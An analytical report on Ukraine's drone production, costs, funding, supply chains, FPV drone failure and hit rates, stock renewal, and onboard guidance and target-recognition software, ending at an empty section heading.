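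Drone totals count a long-range Shahed and an FPV drone as one each, so totals in the millions consist almost entirely of FPV drones. Just Security reports that Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025. At $50,000 each, they would have cost $2.7 billion. Four million FPV drones at $350 each would have cost $1.4 billion. Russia may therefore have spent more on Shahed-type drones than on FPV drones, even though it had more than 70 times as many FPV drones.

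Long-range drones are becoming faster and more numerous. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports a forecast by Ukraine's prime minister. That would be more than the number of Shahed-type drones of all kinds that Russia launched in an average month of 2025. Ukraine's long-range programme involves fewer drones. Ukraine planned just over 1,000 of one model, the Palyanytsia, in 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine to Unleash Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Over 1,000 Palyanytsia Drones*).

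### Whether prices fall with volume

The unit cost of many products follows a learning curve, falling by roughly the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If x is that total and C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the unit cost is C₁x^(−b), and the saving per doubling is 1 − 2^(−b). Fitting this curve requires prices for the same product at several points in time. There is no such series for FPV drones, only isolated prices, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

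By a rough estimate, the average price of an FPV drone fell by about 9 percent each time the total number delivered doubled. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's top defense market segments more than doubled to $6.8 Billion* summarises a Kyiv School of Economics study, which found that the FPV market grew by 110 percent, or 2.1-fold, in 2025. If spending grew by that much while deliveries grew 2.5-fold, the average price fell by 16 percent. The total ever delivered rose from about 1.2 million to 4.2 million, or 1.8 doublings, ignoring the unknown but smaller number from before 2024.

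This is a weak basis for a forecast. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points exactly, so the fit doesn't test whether the curve is right. The result is also sensitive to rounding. If deliveries grew 2.4-fold, the saving per doubling would be about 7 percent. In 2025 Ukraine also started using fibre-optic drones, which cost more and could have hidden a larger fall in the price of ordinary ones.

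Drone makers may also have kept some of the savings from lower production costs instead of passing them on to the army. Their net profits rose from about 10 percent of revenue in 2023 to nearly 14 percent in 2024, based on the totals in OSW's study. But the Kyiv School of Economics found intense competition among FPV makers and continuous pressure to cut unit costs. A modest fall in FPV prices is plausible, but there is no sign of a collapse.

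The average price of a Ukrainian drone has risen. In 2024 the government signed contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias for 1.6 million drones, or about $1,700 each. This year's €30 billion for 9 million drones comes to about $3,900 each. The average probably rose because the mix of drones Ukraine buys has changed. Spending on long-range strike drones grew by 169 percent in 2025, faster than spending on FPV drones, and a few expensive drones can raise the average a lot. If 98 of 100 drones cost $350 and the other two cost $50,000, the average is about $1,340. FPV prices could therefore have fallen while the average rose, so the higher average doesn't weaken the case for putting imperfect guidance on cheap drones.

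### How Ukraine raised output

Ukraine relied on many small companies instead of a few large ones, and their scattered workshops are harder for Russia to destroy than one big factory. OSW counted 41 new companies in the aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025, nearly all of them because of drones. Just Security puts the number of drone makers at more than 500, of which 40 to 50 lead the market, and private firms make about 90 percent of FPV drones. The National Security and Defense Council puts the number at more than 160, but it counts only companies that make FPV drones.

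The state mostly buys drones and leaves private companies to build them, so a company that expects orders can expand without waiting for an official production plan. In July 2025 the Defence Ministry opened an online weapons market, DOT-Chain Defence, as a trial for 12 brigades. By October 2026 more than 500 units were ordering from nearly 300 manufacturers. They had received over 1.4 million items worth more than 95 billion hryvnias, and goods in stock arrived in eight days on average, the procurement agency told РБК-Україна. Brigades choose what they order, so a company whose drones work well can win business directly from their users.

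Civilian parts made this speed possible. FPV drones use the same kinds of motors, batteries and cameras as hobby drones, and factories in China were already making these parts in huge numbers before the war, so a new company could start assembling drones without first building a supply industry. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, although the drones can't do everything that a Patriot can.

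According to Just Security, engineers working alongside combat units study how drones perform and send modified versions back to the front within weeks, whereas certification in the European Union can take years. Speed matters because a new jamming technique can make a design useless within a month. The 3 million FPV drones of 2025 were therefore many successive versions of many designs. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces alone use more than 250 models, by OSW's count.

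### Money

Ukrainian companies could make far more drones than anyone ordered in 2025. The army received about 3 million FPV drones that year, and by January 2026 capacity exceeded 8 million a year. Some of that capacity was new, so the difference overstates how much went unused in 2025, but the Kyiv School of Economics concluded that a shortage of money for domestic purchases had limited total defence output.

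Five million extra FPV drones at $350 each would cost $1.75 billion, a small fraction of the $120 billion that Ukraine needed for its defence in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Produce Over 7 Million Drones in 2026*. But Ukraine expected its partners to pay half of the $120 billion, and the money also has to buy air-defence missiles and artillery shells. In September the defence minister asked partners for $27 billion, with drones and air defence as the priorities (Костенко, 2026, *На дрони і ППО*).

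The totals for Ukraine's drone spending don't match. OSW reports that the 2025 state budget set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for Ukrainian-made drones, and that an amendment in July added about $5 billion. The Kyiv School of Economics valued the entire drone market that year at only $6.3 billion. Its estimate is conservative, because many purchases are secret and brigades buy some equipment themselves, but secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some of the budget probably went unspent, paid for later deliveries or bought other things.

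The funding gap narrowed in 2026, since purchases of 9 million drones would use most of the production capacity of 10 million. In the first half of the year the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, or about $7.5 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026)). Much of the money now comes from an EU defence loan of €60 billion for 2026 and 2027. Drones made up 31 percent of Ukraine's weapons needs at the start of 2026, and Kubilius expects that share to reach 62 percent in 2027.

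Late payments can limit output almost as much as a small budget. Powers reported in October that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available for 2026 was still unused. A manufacturer can't use money that arrives in December to build drones needed in the summer. The EU now plans to start paying for 2027's drones and ammunition in January, from an initial €14.4 billion. Ukraine plans to double its drone supplies and triple its long-range strikes (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*), and it will need the money early to do so.

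### Chinese parts and explosives

Almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security. They buy motors, batteries and electronics from China, and OSW estimates that about 90 percent of the optical fibre on the market comes from there. Ukraine also imported nearly 600,000 finished light Chinese drones in 2024. Units mostly use them for scouting or carrying small charges.

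The National Security and Defense Council reports that Ukraine has localised component production. This may be true of assembly, but Ukraine still depends on imported parts. Circuit boards assembled in Ukraine need imported chips, and motors wound there need permanent magnets. China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets.

OSW doubts that China could cut off supplies to Ukraine. In May 2025 Zelensky said China had stopped supplying drones to Ukraine and the EU, but customs data showed no halt. Many goods reach Ukraine through other countries, and Polish drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. To prevent such indirect shipments, China would have to restrict sales to much of the world.

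Shortages can raise prices even without an embargo. When the world price of optical fibre rose sharply in 2026, the Ukrainian government had to let manufacturers adjust their contract prices to maintain the supply of fibre-optic drones. This is one limit of the learning curve, since a factory that gets better at assembly may still pay more for its materials.

Russia also depends on Chinese parts. Ukrainian intelligence identified 20 Russian companies behind the Molniya family of drones and found that the drones' electronics came mostly from China, as did much of the main manufacturer's factory equipment (UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Molniya Drone Family Expands*). If China sold fewer parts to everyone, it would slow drone production for both armies, but if it favoured one army, that army could quickly gain an advantage.

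Explosives production has to grow along with drone production. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia plans to produce 7.8 million drone warheads in 2026, slightly more than the 7.3 million FPV drones it expects Russia to make. If each warhead held just one kilogram of explosive, Russia would need 7,800 tonnes. Armies can get cameras and batteries from large consumer industries, but there is no such industry for explosives, and drone warheads compete with artillery for the supply.

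### Workers, factories and quality

Ukraine is also short of skilled workers. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left since 2022, and Just Security reports that one large defence company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical jobs. Meduza reports that property owners are reluctant to rent space to drone makers because Russia might bomb the building. Some companies are expanding abroad instead. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened a factory in Estonia, and others are setting up production in Britain and Germany. These factories would add to Europe's drone output, which Kubilius put at one-sixth of Ukraine's (Степаненко, in *Європа виробляє в шість разів менше дронів, ніж Україна*).

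Rapid growth has made quality uneven. OSW found wide differences in how workshops assemble drones and in the standards they follow. According to Just Security, some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them, and units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives. Factory output is therefore larger than the number of drones crews can use without rework.

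In December 2024 Ukraine began requiring suppliers to certify their drones. OSW reports that the rules delayed deliveries and created new opportunities for corruption, since a sale now depended on having the right papers. For a cheap drone, the delay can easily do more harm than the defects. If one in ten $400 drones didn't work, each working drone would effectively cost $444, and an army short of drones would probably accept that rather than wait months for better ones.

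In March 2026 the Defence Ministry began to base its direct purchases on battlefield data, so that the state buys models that have hit targets. This should reward good manufacturers without delaying every delivery for an inspection. Crews also end up doing part of the testing, and a bad new model loses its orders only after they have flown enough of the drones to notice the problem.

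## How many drones fail, and why losses speed up renewal

About a third of the FPV drones that reach a front-line crew hit their target and explode, judging by the most detailed count from a crew member. Nearly all the others crash or end up as spare parts, so an army at war must keep replacing its drones. A new feature can therefore spread through the whole stock within months if factories build it into every new drone.

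### From the box to the target

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak army officer, reports statistics kept while serving with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. A quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. In 43 percent of the sorties the team flew, the drone hit its intended target and exploded.

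The table applies these percentages to 100 drones. It assumes that the crew cannot repair any of the faulty drones and that each failed sortie has only one cause.

| What goes wrong | Drones lost | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| Fault found before take-off | 25 | 75 |
| Enemy jamming | 23 | 52 |
| Jamming by the crew's own side, or interference from other drones | 5 | 47 |
| Pilot error, dead battery, enemy fire and other causes | 7 | 40 |
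| Warhead fails to explode | 8 | 32 |

Enemy jamming brought down drones on 31 percent of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. The team's figure leaves out many drones that jamming would have stopped, because the team usually did not fly when it knew jammers were on, although commanders sometimes insisted.

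About 3 percent of sorties failed because the team's own side switched on jammers without warning. At least another 3 percent failed because another drone was using the same frequency. As many as a dozen teams could compete for a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one.

The seven drones in the fourth row are those left after subtracting the losses whose causes Jajcay measured, so nobody knows how they divide between pilots, batteries and enemy fire. Even experienced pilots routinely crashed into trees and power lines. Enemy fire probably brings down only a small share of FPV drones. Ukraine said it had neutralised 260,000 Russian drones in 2026 by mid-August, according to UK Defence Journal. If Russia was using drones at the rate of 10 million a year that Ukraine forecast, that would be about 4 percent of the drones it used in that period.

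Weather mostly prevents sorties rather than ending them. The team could not fly in wind, rain, snow or fog, and few of its drones had night vision, in a country where winter nights last 14 hours. When Jajcay included missions that commanders requested but the team declined, the success rate fell from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined 30 to 53 percent of requests. Declined missions don't use up drones, so the 43 percent figure is better for estimating how many drones a hit takes.

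These numbers come from a single team in one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. Jajcay doesn't give the total number of sorties, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The team flew radio-controlled drones, before fibre-optic drones became common.

### Hits that do not destroy

A drone can explode on a tank without disabling it. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) estimates the chances of a hit and of disabling the target separately. In its model, an FPV drone attacking a standard armoured vehicle with no jammers or other defences against drones has a 72 percent chance of hitting it and a 50 percent chance overall of disabling it, so about 69 percent of hits disable the vehicle. At that rate, the 32 drones that explode on target would disable about 22 vehicles if each hit a different one.

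The model's average chance of disabling a vehicle falls to 19 percent per attack if the vehicle has added armour and jamming support. The model's inputs are illustrative, based on interviews and public footage. In the same article, data from Ukrainian special forces showed that it took 10 to 15 FPV drones on average to stop a heavily modified armoured vehicle. That is a success rate of about 7 to 10 percent, roughly half the model's estimate or less. At that rate, the 75 drones that took off would stop only five to eight such vehicles.

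Even a drone strike that destroys something may add little. Jajcay found that in most of the team's missions, another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone that drops bombs, had already hit the target. Fewer than one mission in ten was a successful precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made. Commanders had the drones and saw no reason not to use them, so frequent use alone does not show that a weapon is effective.

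### Different denominators

Published success rates for FPV drones run from 10 to 70 percent, and much of this range comes from differences in what people count. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, draws on fieldwork in Ukraine to survey the fighting in 2024. It reports that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to *reach* their targets. OSW gives the same range for strikes that fail to *destroy* their targets, which is a different claim. If 70 percent of drones never arrived and half of the rest destroyed their targets, 85 percent would fail to destroy their targets.

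OSW also reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. This could be consistent with RUSI's finding if "accuracy" covers only drones that got past the jamming, but OSW doesn't define the term.

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, destroyed or damaged 76,859 targets in 100 days in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. Crews flew 402,832 sorties in that time. A breakdown published by Aeronaut shows that 205,122 of these were reconnaissance flights, which leaves 197,710 strike missions. The success rate is 39 percent for strike missions, or 19 percent if reconnaissance flights are included.

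| Source | Rate | Out of | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | 43% | Sorties flown | Hits the intended target and explodes |
| Jajcay | 20–30% | Missions requested | Hits the intended target and explodes |
| RUSI | 20–40% | FPV drones | Reaches the target |
| CSIS interviews | 10–15% | Missions | Success as operators judge it |
| *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* | 20–50% | FPV drones | "Effectiveness", undefined |
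| Unmanned Systems Forces | 19% | All sorties | Target destroyed or damaged |
| Unmanned Systems Forces | 39% | Strike sorties | Target destroyed or damaged |

Jajcay's rate would be about 53 percent if it included the drones that struck the target but failed to explode. CSIS's rate is the lowest in the table, and the operators who gave it may well have been counting only destroyed targets. The estimates also cover different units and months, so no adjustment will make them agree exactly. Most of the evidence fits a hit rate of 20 to 50 percent for radio-controlled FPV drones that take off.

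### Ukraine's count of verified strikes

Ukraine now counts drone strikes centrally because it rewards units for them. Units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for drones, ground robots and jammers in an online store, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Crews record their strikes in DELTA, the military's battlefield information system, and specialists at Brave1, the state's defence technology agency, verify them. The monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to more than 257,000 in October, and by November 19 the year's total had passed 2 million, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026).

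These totals count hits but not launches. Strikes rose 2.4-fold between January and October, but crews also received far more drones in 2026 than a year earlier, so the increase doesn't show that drones became more accurate. Besides FPV drone hits on soldiers and vehicles, the totals include strikes on shelters and enemy drones shot down, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

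Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports 819,737 video-confirmed strikes by FPV drones and bombers in 2025. The army received about 3 million FPV drones that year, so there were roughly 27 strikes for every 100 delivered. The figure for FPV drones alone is lower, because bombers fly many missions each and must account for some of the strikes. Counting hits that left no usable video and excluding drones still unused at the end of the year would raise it. The estimate is fairly close to the 32 hits per 100 drones implied by Jajcay's count, which comes from entirely different data.

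Better figures should be possible soon. Since early 2026, crews have recorded the drone type, route and mission in a digital log, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had collected more than 150,000 reports soon after the log was introduced. With launches and hits in one system, the ministry can calculate a hit rate for each drone model.

### Long-range attack drones

Long-range drones don't rely on a link to a pilot, but they spend hours over territory where the enemy can shoot at them or jam their satellite navigation. Their success depends heavily on their speed and how well the enemy defends the target.

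| Drones | Period | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, all types | January–March 2025 | 5% |
| Russian, all types | April–June 2025 | 15% |
| Russian, jet-powered | September 2026 | About 45% |
| Russian, jet-powered | Early December 2026 | Up to 20% |
| Russian, ordinary Shahed types | Early December 2026 | 0–5% |
| Ukrainian, against well-defended sites | 2025 | About 7–10% |
| Ukrainian, medium range | July 2026 | 86% |

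The 2025 figures for Russian drones come from Ukrainian air force officials, as reported by Petriv in *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*, and the 2026 figures come from Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, and about 1,230 got past the defences. Three months later, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces were stopping at least 80 percent. F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet-powered drones Ukraine shoots down, but they are short of missiles, so the improvement may not last.

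Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended site in Russia, about 10 arrive, according to Ukrainian officers who spoke to RUSI researchers. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each. Many carry only a small charge because fuel for the long flight takes up most of the weight, and the damage is often easy to repair. RUSI concluded that less than 10 percent of munitions in the whole campaign reached a target and even fewer had an effect (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

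By contrast, Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes* reports that 86 percent of the drones in Ukraine's medium-range campaign reach their targets. Distance probably explains part of the difference. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) found that Russian drones did better against places near the front or the border, where flights are shorter and routes are easier to plan.

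A long-range drone can also be useful without reaching its target. Both sides send large numbers of drones to exhaust air defences before missiles follow, and a drone that draws an expensive interceptor has served that purpose. Counting only the drones that reach their targets therefore understates what long-range drones achieve.

### How fast the stock turns over

An FPV drone is lost after one flight whether it hits or misses, so the rate of renewal depends on how fast crews use drones. Better guidance would slow renewal only if it led crews to fly fewer missions.

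Suppose the stock stays the same size, factories replace every drone that leaves it, and crews pick drones from it at random. Let T be the average time between factory and use. In each short interval dt, crews use up a fraction dt/T of the old drones that remain, so the share of old drones falls to e^(−t/T) after time t. If every new drone carries a new feature, the share of the stock with that feature is

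1 − e^(−t/T).

With a T of three months, the share replaced is 63 percent after three months, 86 percent after six and 95 percent after nine. If cars lasted 15 years on average and left the road at random, the same formula would give 45 years to replace 95 percent of them. Old cars are more likely to leave the road than new ones, which shortens the time, but even if every car lasted exactly 15 years, replacing nearly all of them would take well over a decade.

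No one has published a measured value of T for Ukraine, but it can be roughly estimated from drone consumption. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year. If these were all FPV drones and the army received 3 million, at most 600,000 remained, enough for three months. If a quarter of those delivered were faulty, none would have been left. However, Molloy puts 2025 production at 4.5 million FPV drones, which would leave 2.1 million, or more than ten months' supply. This production figure is higher than most other estimates and probably includes other types of drone. Three months is a reasonable guess for T, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

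The formula's biggest weakness is its assumption that every new drone has the feature. Some won't, because factories have old parts to use up and contracts to finish. Suppose production lines take six months on average to switch, and the share of new drones without the feature shrinks exponentially. With the same T of three months, only 60 percent of the stock has the feature after nine months, and reaching 95 percent takes 22 months. If half of the production lines never switch, the share can't rise above 50 percent, however many drones the army loses.

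Stockpiles slow renewal too. If an army keeps half of its drones in an untouched reserve, that half stays old, although the drones that crews fly are renewed as fast as before. Renewal also depends on which drones a unit uses first. If every drone waited three months before use, a unit that always flew its oldest drones first would finish the change in exactly three months. Old drones could stay on the shelves for years if the unit preferred the newest.

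Growth in the stock and upgrades to existing drones also speed the change up. If the stock doubles every year, new drones make up more of it, and reaching 95 percent takes about 7.7 months instead of nine. Units can add the feature to drones they already have. If they converted 10 percent of their old drones a month, a stock of constant size would reach 95 percent in about seven months.

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that drones with fibre-optic cable now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. If every new drone had come with a cable, that increase would have taken slightly less than one period of T according to the formula, or about three months on the assumption above.

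Even a stock that renews quickly may never be fully up to date. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution say Russia can modify its long-range drones again after two or three months, while an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). If T were also three months for these drones, only 49 to 63 percent of the stock would have one modification when the next arrived. Defenders would then face several versions at once, some of which they could already counter.

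### Why output is not stock

High losses also use up most of what factories make. In a steady state, the stock of drones equals the rate of output multiplied by T, the average time a drone lasts. A country that makes 600,000 drones a month has a stock of 1.8 million if T is three months. If heavier fighting cuts T to one month and production stays the same, the stock is renewed three times as fast but falls to 600,000.

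Figures for 2024 are consistent with high consumption. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the analyst Samuel Bendett estimated that Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones that year, roughly two-thirds of the 2.2 million it made. Molloy's figure is about 10,000 a month, less than a tenth of Bendett's rate, but it may cover only early 2024 or only some units. Bendett's estimate fits factory deliveries much better.

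Consumption has continued to rise with output. At 32 hits per 100 drones, the 2 million verified strikes of 2026 would have taken more than 6 million FPV drones, although bombers made some of those strikes. Ukraine will likely produce 7 to 10 million drones of all types over the whole year, so it has probably already used a large part of that output. Front-line units can run short even when national totals are high. In 2025 OSW estimated that a typical brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500.

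After a ceasefire, new drones would add to the stock instead of replacing losses. If the country in the example kept making 600,000 drones a month and used none, its stock would grow from 1.8 million to 7.2 million in nine months. Three-quarters of those drones would have a feature introduced on the day the fighting stopped, compared with 95 percent if the war had gone on. Unless the army scrapped or converted the original 1.8 million, reaching 95 percent would take almost five years.

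## From remote control to onboard guidance

Terminal guidance probably makes average crews much more accurate. The best-known estimate is that it raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but this comes from interviews, not a controlled test. Ukraine uses up its drones fast enough that the feature could spread within months. But at the end of 2025 most of its drones still had no guidance, and by September 2026 the National Guard had mostly chosen fibre-optic cable instead to avoid jamming.

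### Steering the last stretch

The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, places a marker over it and flips a switch. The software then compares each video frame with the one before, works out where the marked object has moved, and turns the drone towards it. The software needs only the drone's camera, so the drone keeps following the target if a jammer or a hill cuts the link to the pilot.

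The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep updating the target's outline as the view changes, according to CSIS. Simpler systems follow only a patch of pixels, so they can lose the target when a shadow or a branch crosses it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) cites a pilot with the call sign Mex, who said his system could already recognize cars and motorcycles and correct the point he had marked.

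In a *New York Times Magazine* article reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, Chivers (2025) describes watching a trial of a guidance module made by another Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics. The pilot marked a moving car from less than a mile away and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived almost to the windshield before he took over again, and for the next half hour the driver could not get away from it. The conditions were easy, with daylight, a slow car, a clear view and no other traffic.

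The distance at which the pilot can hand over control matters because portable jammers cover about 200 to 300 metres around a vehicle or position. A fast FPV drone covers about 31 metres a second. NORDA's early modules could lock on from 400 metres, which gave the pilot about three seconds to mark the target before the drone entered a 300-metre jamming zone. By summer 2025 the company had raised the lock-on range to 2,000 metres, which gives the pilot almost a minute.

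That extra range is hard to use, because a distant target fills very little of the picture. A seven-metre tank at 2,000 metres looks no bigger than a person at 500. CSIS heard that target recognition worked from an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets even at 500 metres. The two sources may have been describing different cameras.

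Terminal guidance doesn't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. This happens often because Russian forces jam along the front line as well as around valuable equipment. One widely used Ukrainian system therefore lets the pilot lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through a jammed area. The pilot can look for a target once the signal returns on the other side.

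### Finding the way without satellites

A drone can navigate by camera in two ways. The first, visual odometry, measures how features on the ground move across the picture and uses this to estimate how far the drone has moved, and in which direction. Small errors accumulate, so if the estimate drifted by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone would be a kilometre off after 100 kilometres. The second compares the camera's view with satellite or terrain images stored on board. Each match gives a new position and removes the accumulated error.

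Long-range drones need onboard guidance most. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, usually on a route of more than 1,000 waypoints that avoids air defences. An American company, Vermeer, sells a module that guides a drone by matching the view from its cameras to a three-dimensional map. An enemy cannot jam the module because it neither sends nor receives a signal.

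Russia is also moving toward onboard guidance. Kryzhanivska reported in October 2026 that Russia was expected to start using an image-matching module at scale on its drones and missiles at night. Ukraine might then have to rethink how it lights its roads, since lit roads could help a drone identify its location.

Both methods need visible, distinctive ground. The American drone maker Skydio could at first use visual odometry only below 30 metres, because its cameras picked up too few features from higher up. It later raised the limit to 300 metres. The US Air Force has hired Vermeer to develop a version that looks up at the sky, for flights above clouds or over water. During a field test described in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), light rain sent an attack drone off course, and the drone took 20 minutes to find its target without help.

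### Recognising objects

Object recognition software learns from thousands of labelled pictures and then marks similar shapes in new video. On the Bumblebee, an American-backed drone in Ukraine, it draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot notices them. The pilot can then choose a target sooner and from farther away.

Current systems recognise only broad categories. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She told Nover, in an interview for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that it had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but such mistakes are a main reason Ukrainian commanders keep a person in charge of the decision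 to strike.

### Where the software fails

The same conditions affect the three functions differently.

| Condition | Following a marked target | Navigating by camera | Recognising objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, fog, rain or snow | The target disappears from view | The ground disappears from view | The software misses objects |
| Trees, debris and other clutter | The lock can slip to something nearby | Little effect from high up | The software misses hidden people and vehicles |
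| Decoys and camouflage | The drone flies at whatever the pilot marked | Little effect | The software accepts a decoy or overlooks a target |
| Changed light or season | Shadows alter the target's outline | The ground no longer matches the stored images | Accuracy falls until developers retrain the software |
| Fast or turning target | The target leaves the picture | No effect | Blur makes the target harder to classify |

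*Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that a commander in Ukraine's National Guard tested guided drones "a couple of times" and found that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. The article also reports trouble tracking soldiers in woodland. The commander expected the software to be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving into a pile of debris at the last moment.

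Reports conflict on whether AI drones can hit moving targets. The subtitle of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* states that Ukraine's AI drones "can’t hit moving trucks yet". But a pilot told Chivers that a self-steering Bumblebee had stopped a moving supply truck in January 2025, and one maker claims hits on vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres an hour. The products differ widely, so findings about one may not apply to others.

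CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software, but also says the software can identify them. Both can be true, since a model trained on many pictures of inflatable tanks may recognise another one and still mistake a new kind of decoy for a real target. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry tries to catch this weakness by testing models on separate pictures of tanks in unusual colours, in bushes or behind nets.

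### Why small models are enough

Following a marked vehicle for 20 seconds is a narrow task. The software only has to recognize a few dozen kinds of object, and it doesn't need to analyze the battle or plan a route. But it must process about 30 frames a second on a cheap chip that the drone can carry and power. Bondar told Nover that there is no point in putting something sophisticated and expensive on a drone that flies once.

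The Defence Ministry's AI team first tried to cover everything with one system, then found that several small models, each trained on footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were more accurate. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, developers often tailor the training pictures to one sector of the front and one type of drone. They usually start from free, publicly available models that already recognise common objects, so they need far fewer pictures of their own.

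A small model is also quick to update. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network that detects aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings to recognise a new type of drone. However, a model trained for one place, season and camera may do badly in other conditions. Ukraine has more than 2 million hours of combat drone footage, but DroneXL reports that much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras, whose poor pictures limit what any model can learn.

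### The CSIS findings

Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published the CSIS study in March 2025. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. They told her that autonomous navigation, which here mainly means terminal guidance, raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could often do the job of eight or nine. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates.

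The study sums this up as making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", which understates its own numbers. A rise from 20 to 70 percent is 3.5-fold, but a rise from 10 to 80 percent is eightfold. The smaller multiple fits only if the pilots' success rate was already near 20 percent.

Interviewees also said that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas FPV pilots normally need many hours of flying. But a day's training covers only part of the job if the pilot still has to fly the drone to the target area and find a target. Onboard guidance takes over the hardest manoeuvre, the final approach to a target that may be moving. A pilot who has tested the Bumblebee since its early days told Chivers that only a professional could fly it at first, but that a beginner can now.

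The success rates have three weaknesses. A drone can count as successful just for coming within a "reasonable radius" of its target. Bondar's interviewees included manufacturers, who gain from high numbers. No one randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar crews and counted every launch.

Without such a comparison, the software may get credit for hits that came from good crews and easy targets. The Bumblebee's makers claim a direct-hit rate of more than 70 percent, but Chivers reports that they supplied it to some of Ukraine's best-run units. A hit rate can also leave out drones that never got close enough to lock on. If 60 percent of launched drones locked on and 80 percent of those hit, the hit rate would be 80 percent per lock but 48 percent per launch.

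Jajcay's count of FPV losses in the Donbas gives a rough check. Of 75 drones that took off, 32 exploded on the intended target and jamming or interference stopped 28. If guidance had saved all 28, and they had exploded on target at the same rate as the other drones that arrived, there would have been about 54 successful strikes, or 72 percent, which is within CSIS's range. But if only half of the jamming happened after the pilot could have marked a target, the figure would be about 57 percent. Guidance also doesn't prevent warhead failures. A doubling of the hit rate for ordinary crews therefore seems more plausible than a fivefold rise, unless they start from a very low rate.

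### Other evidence on hit rates

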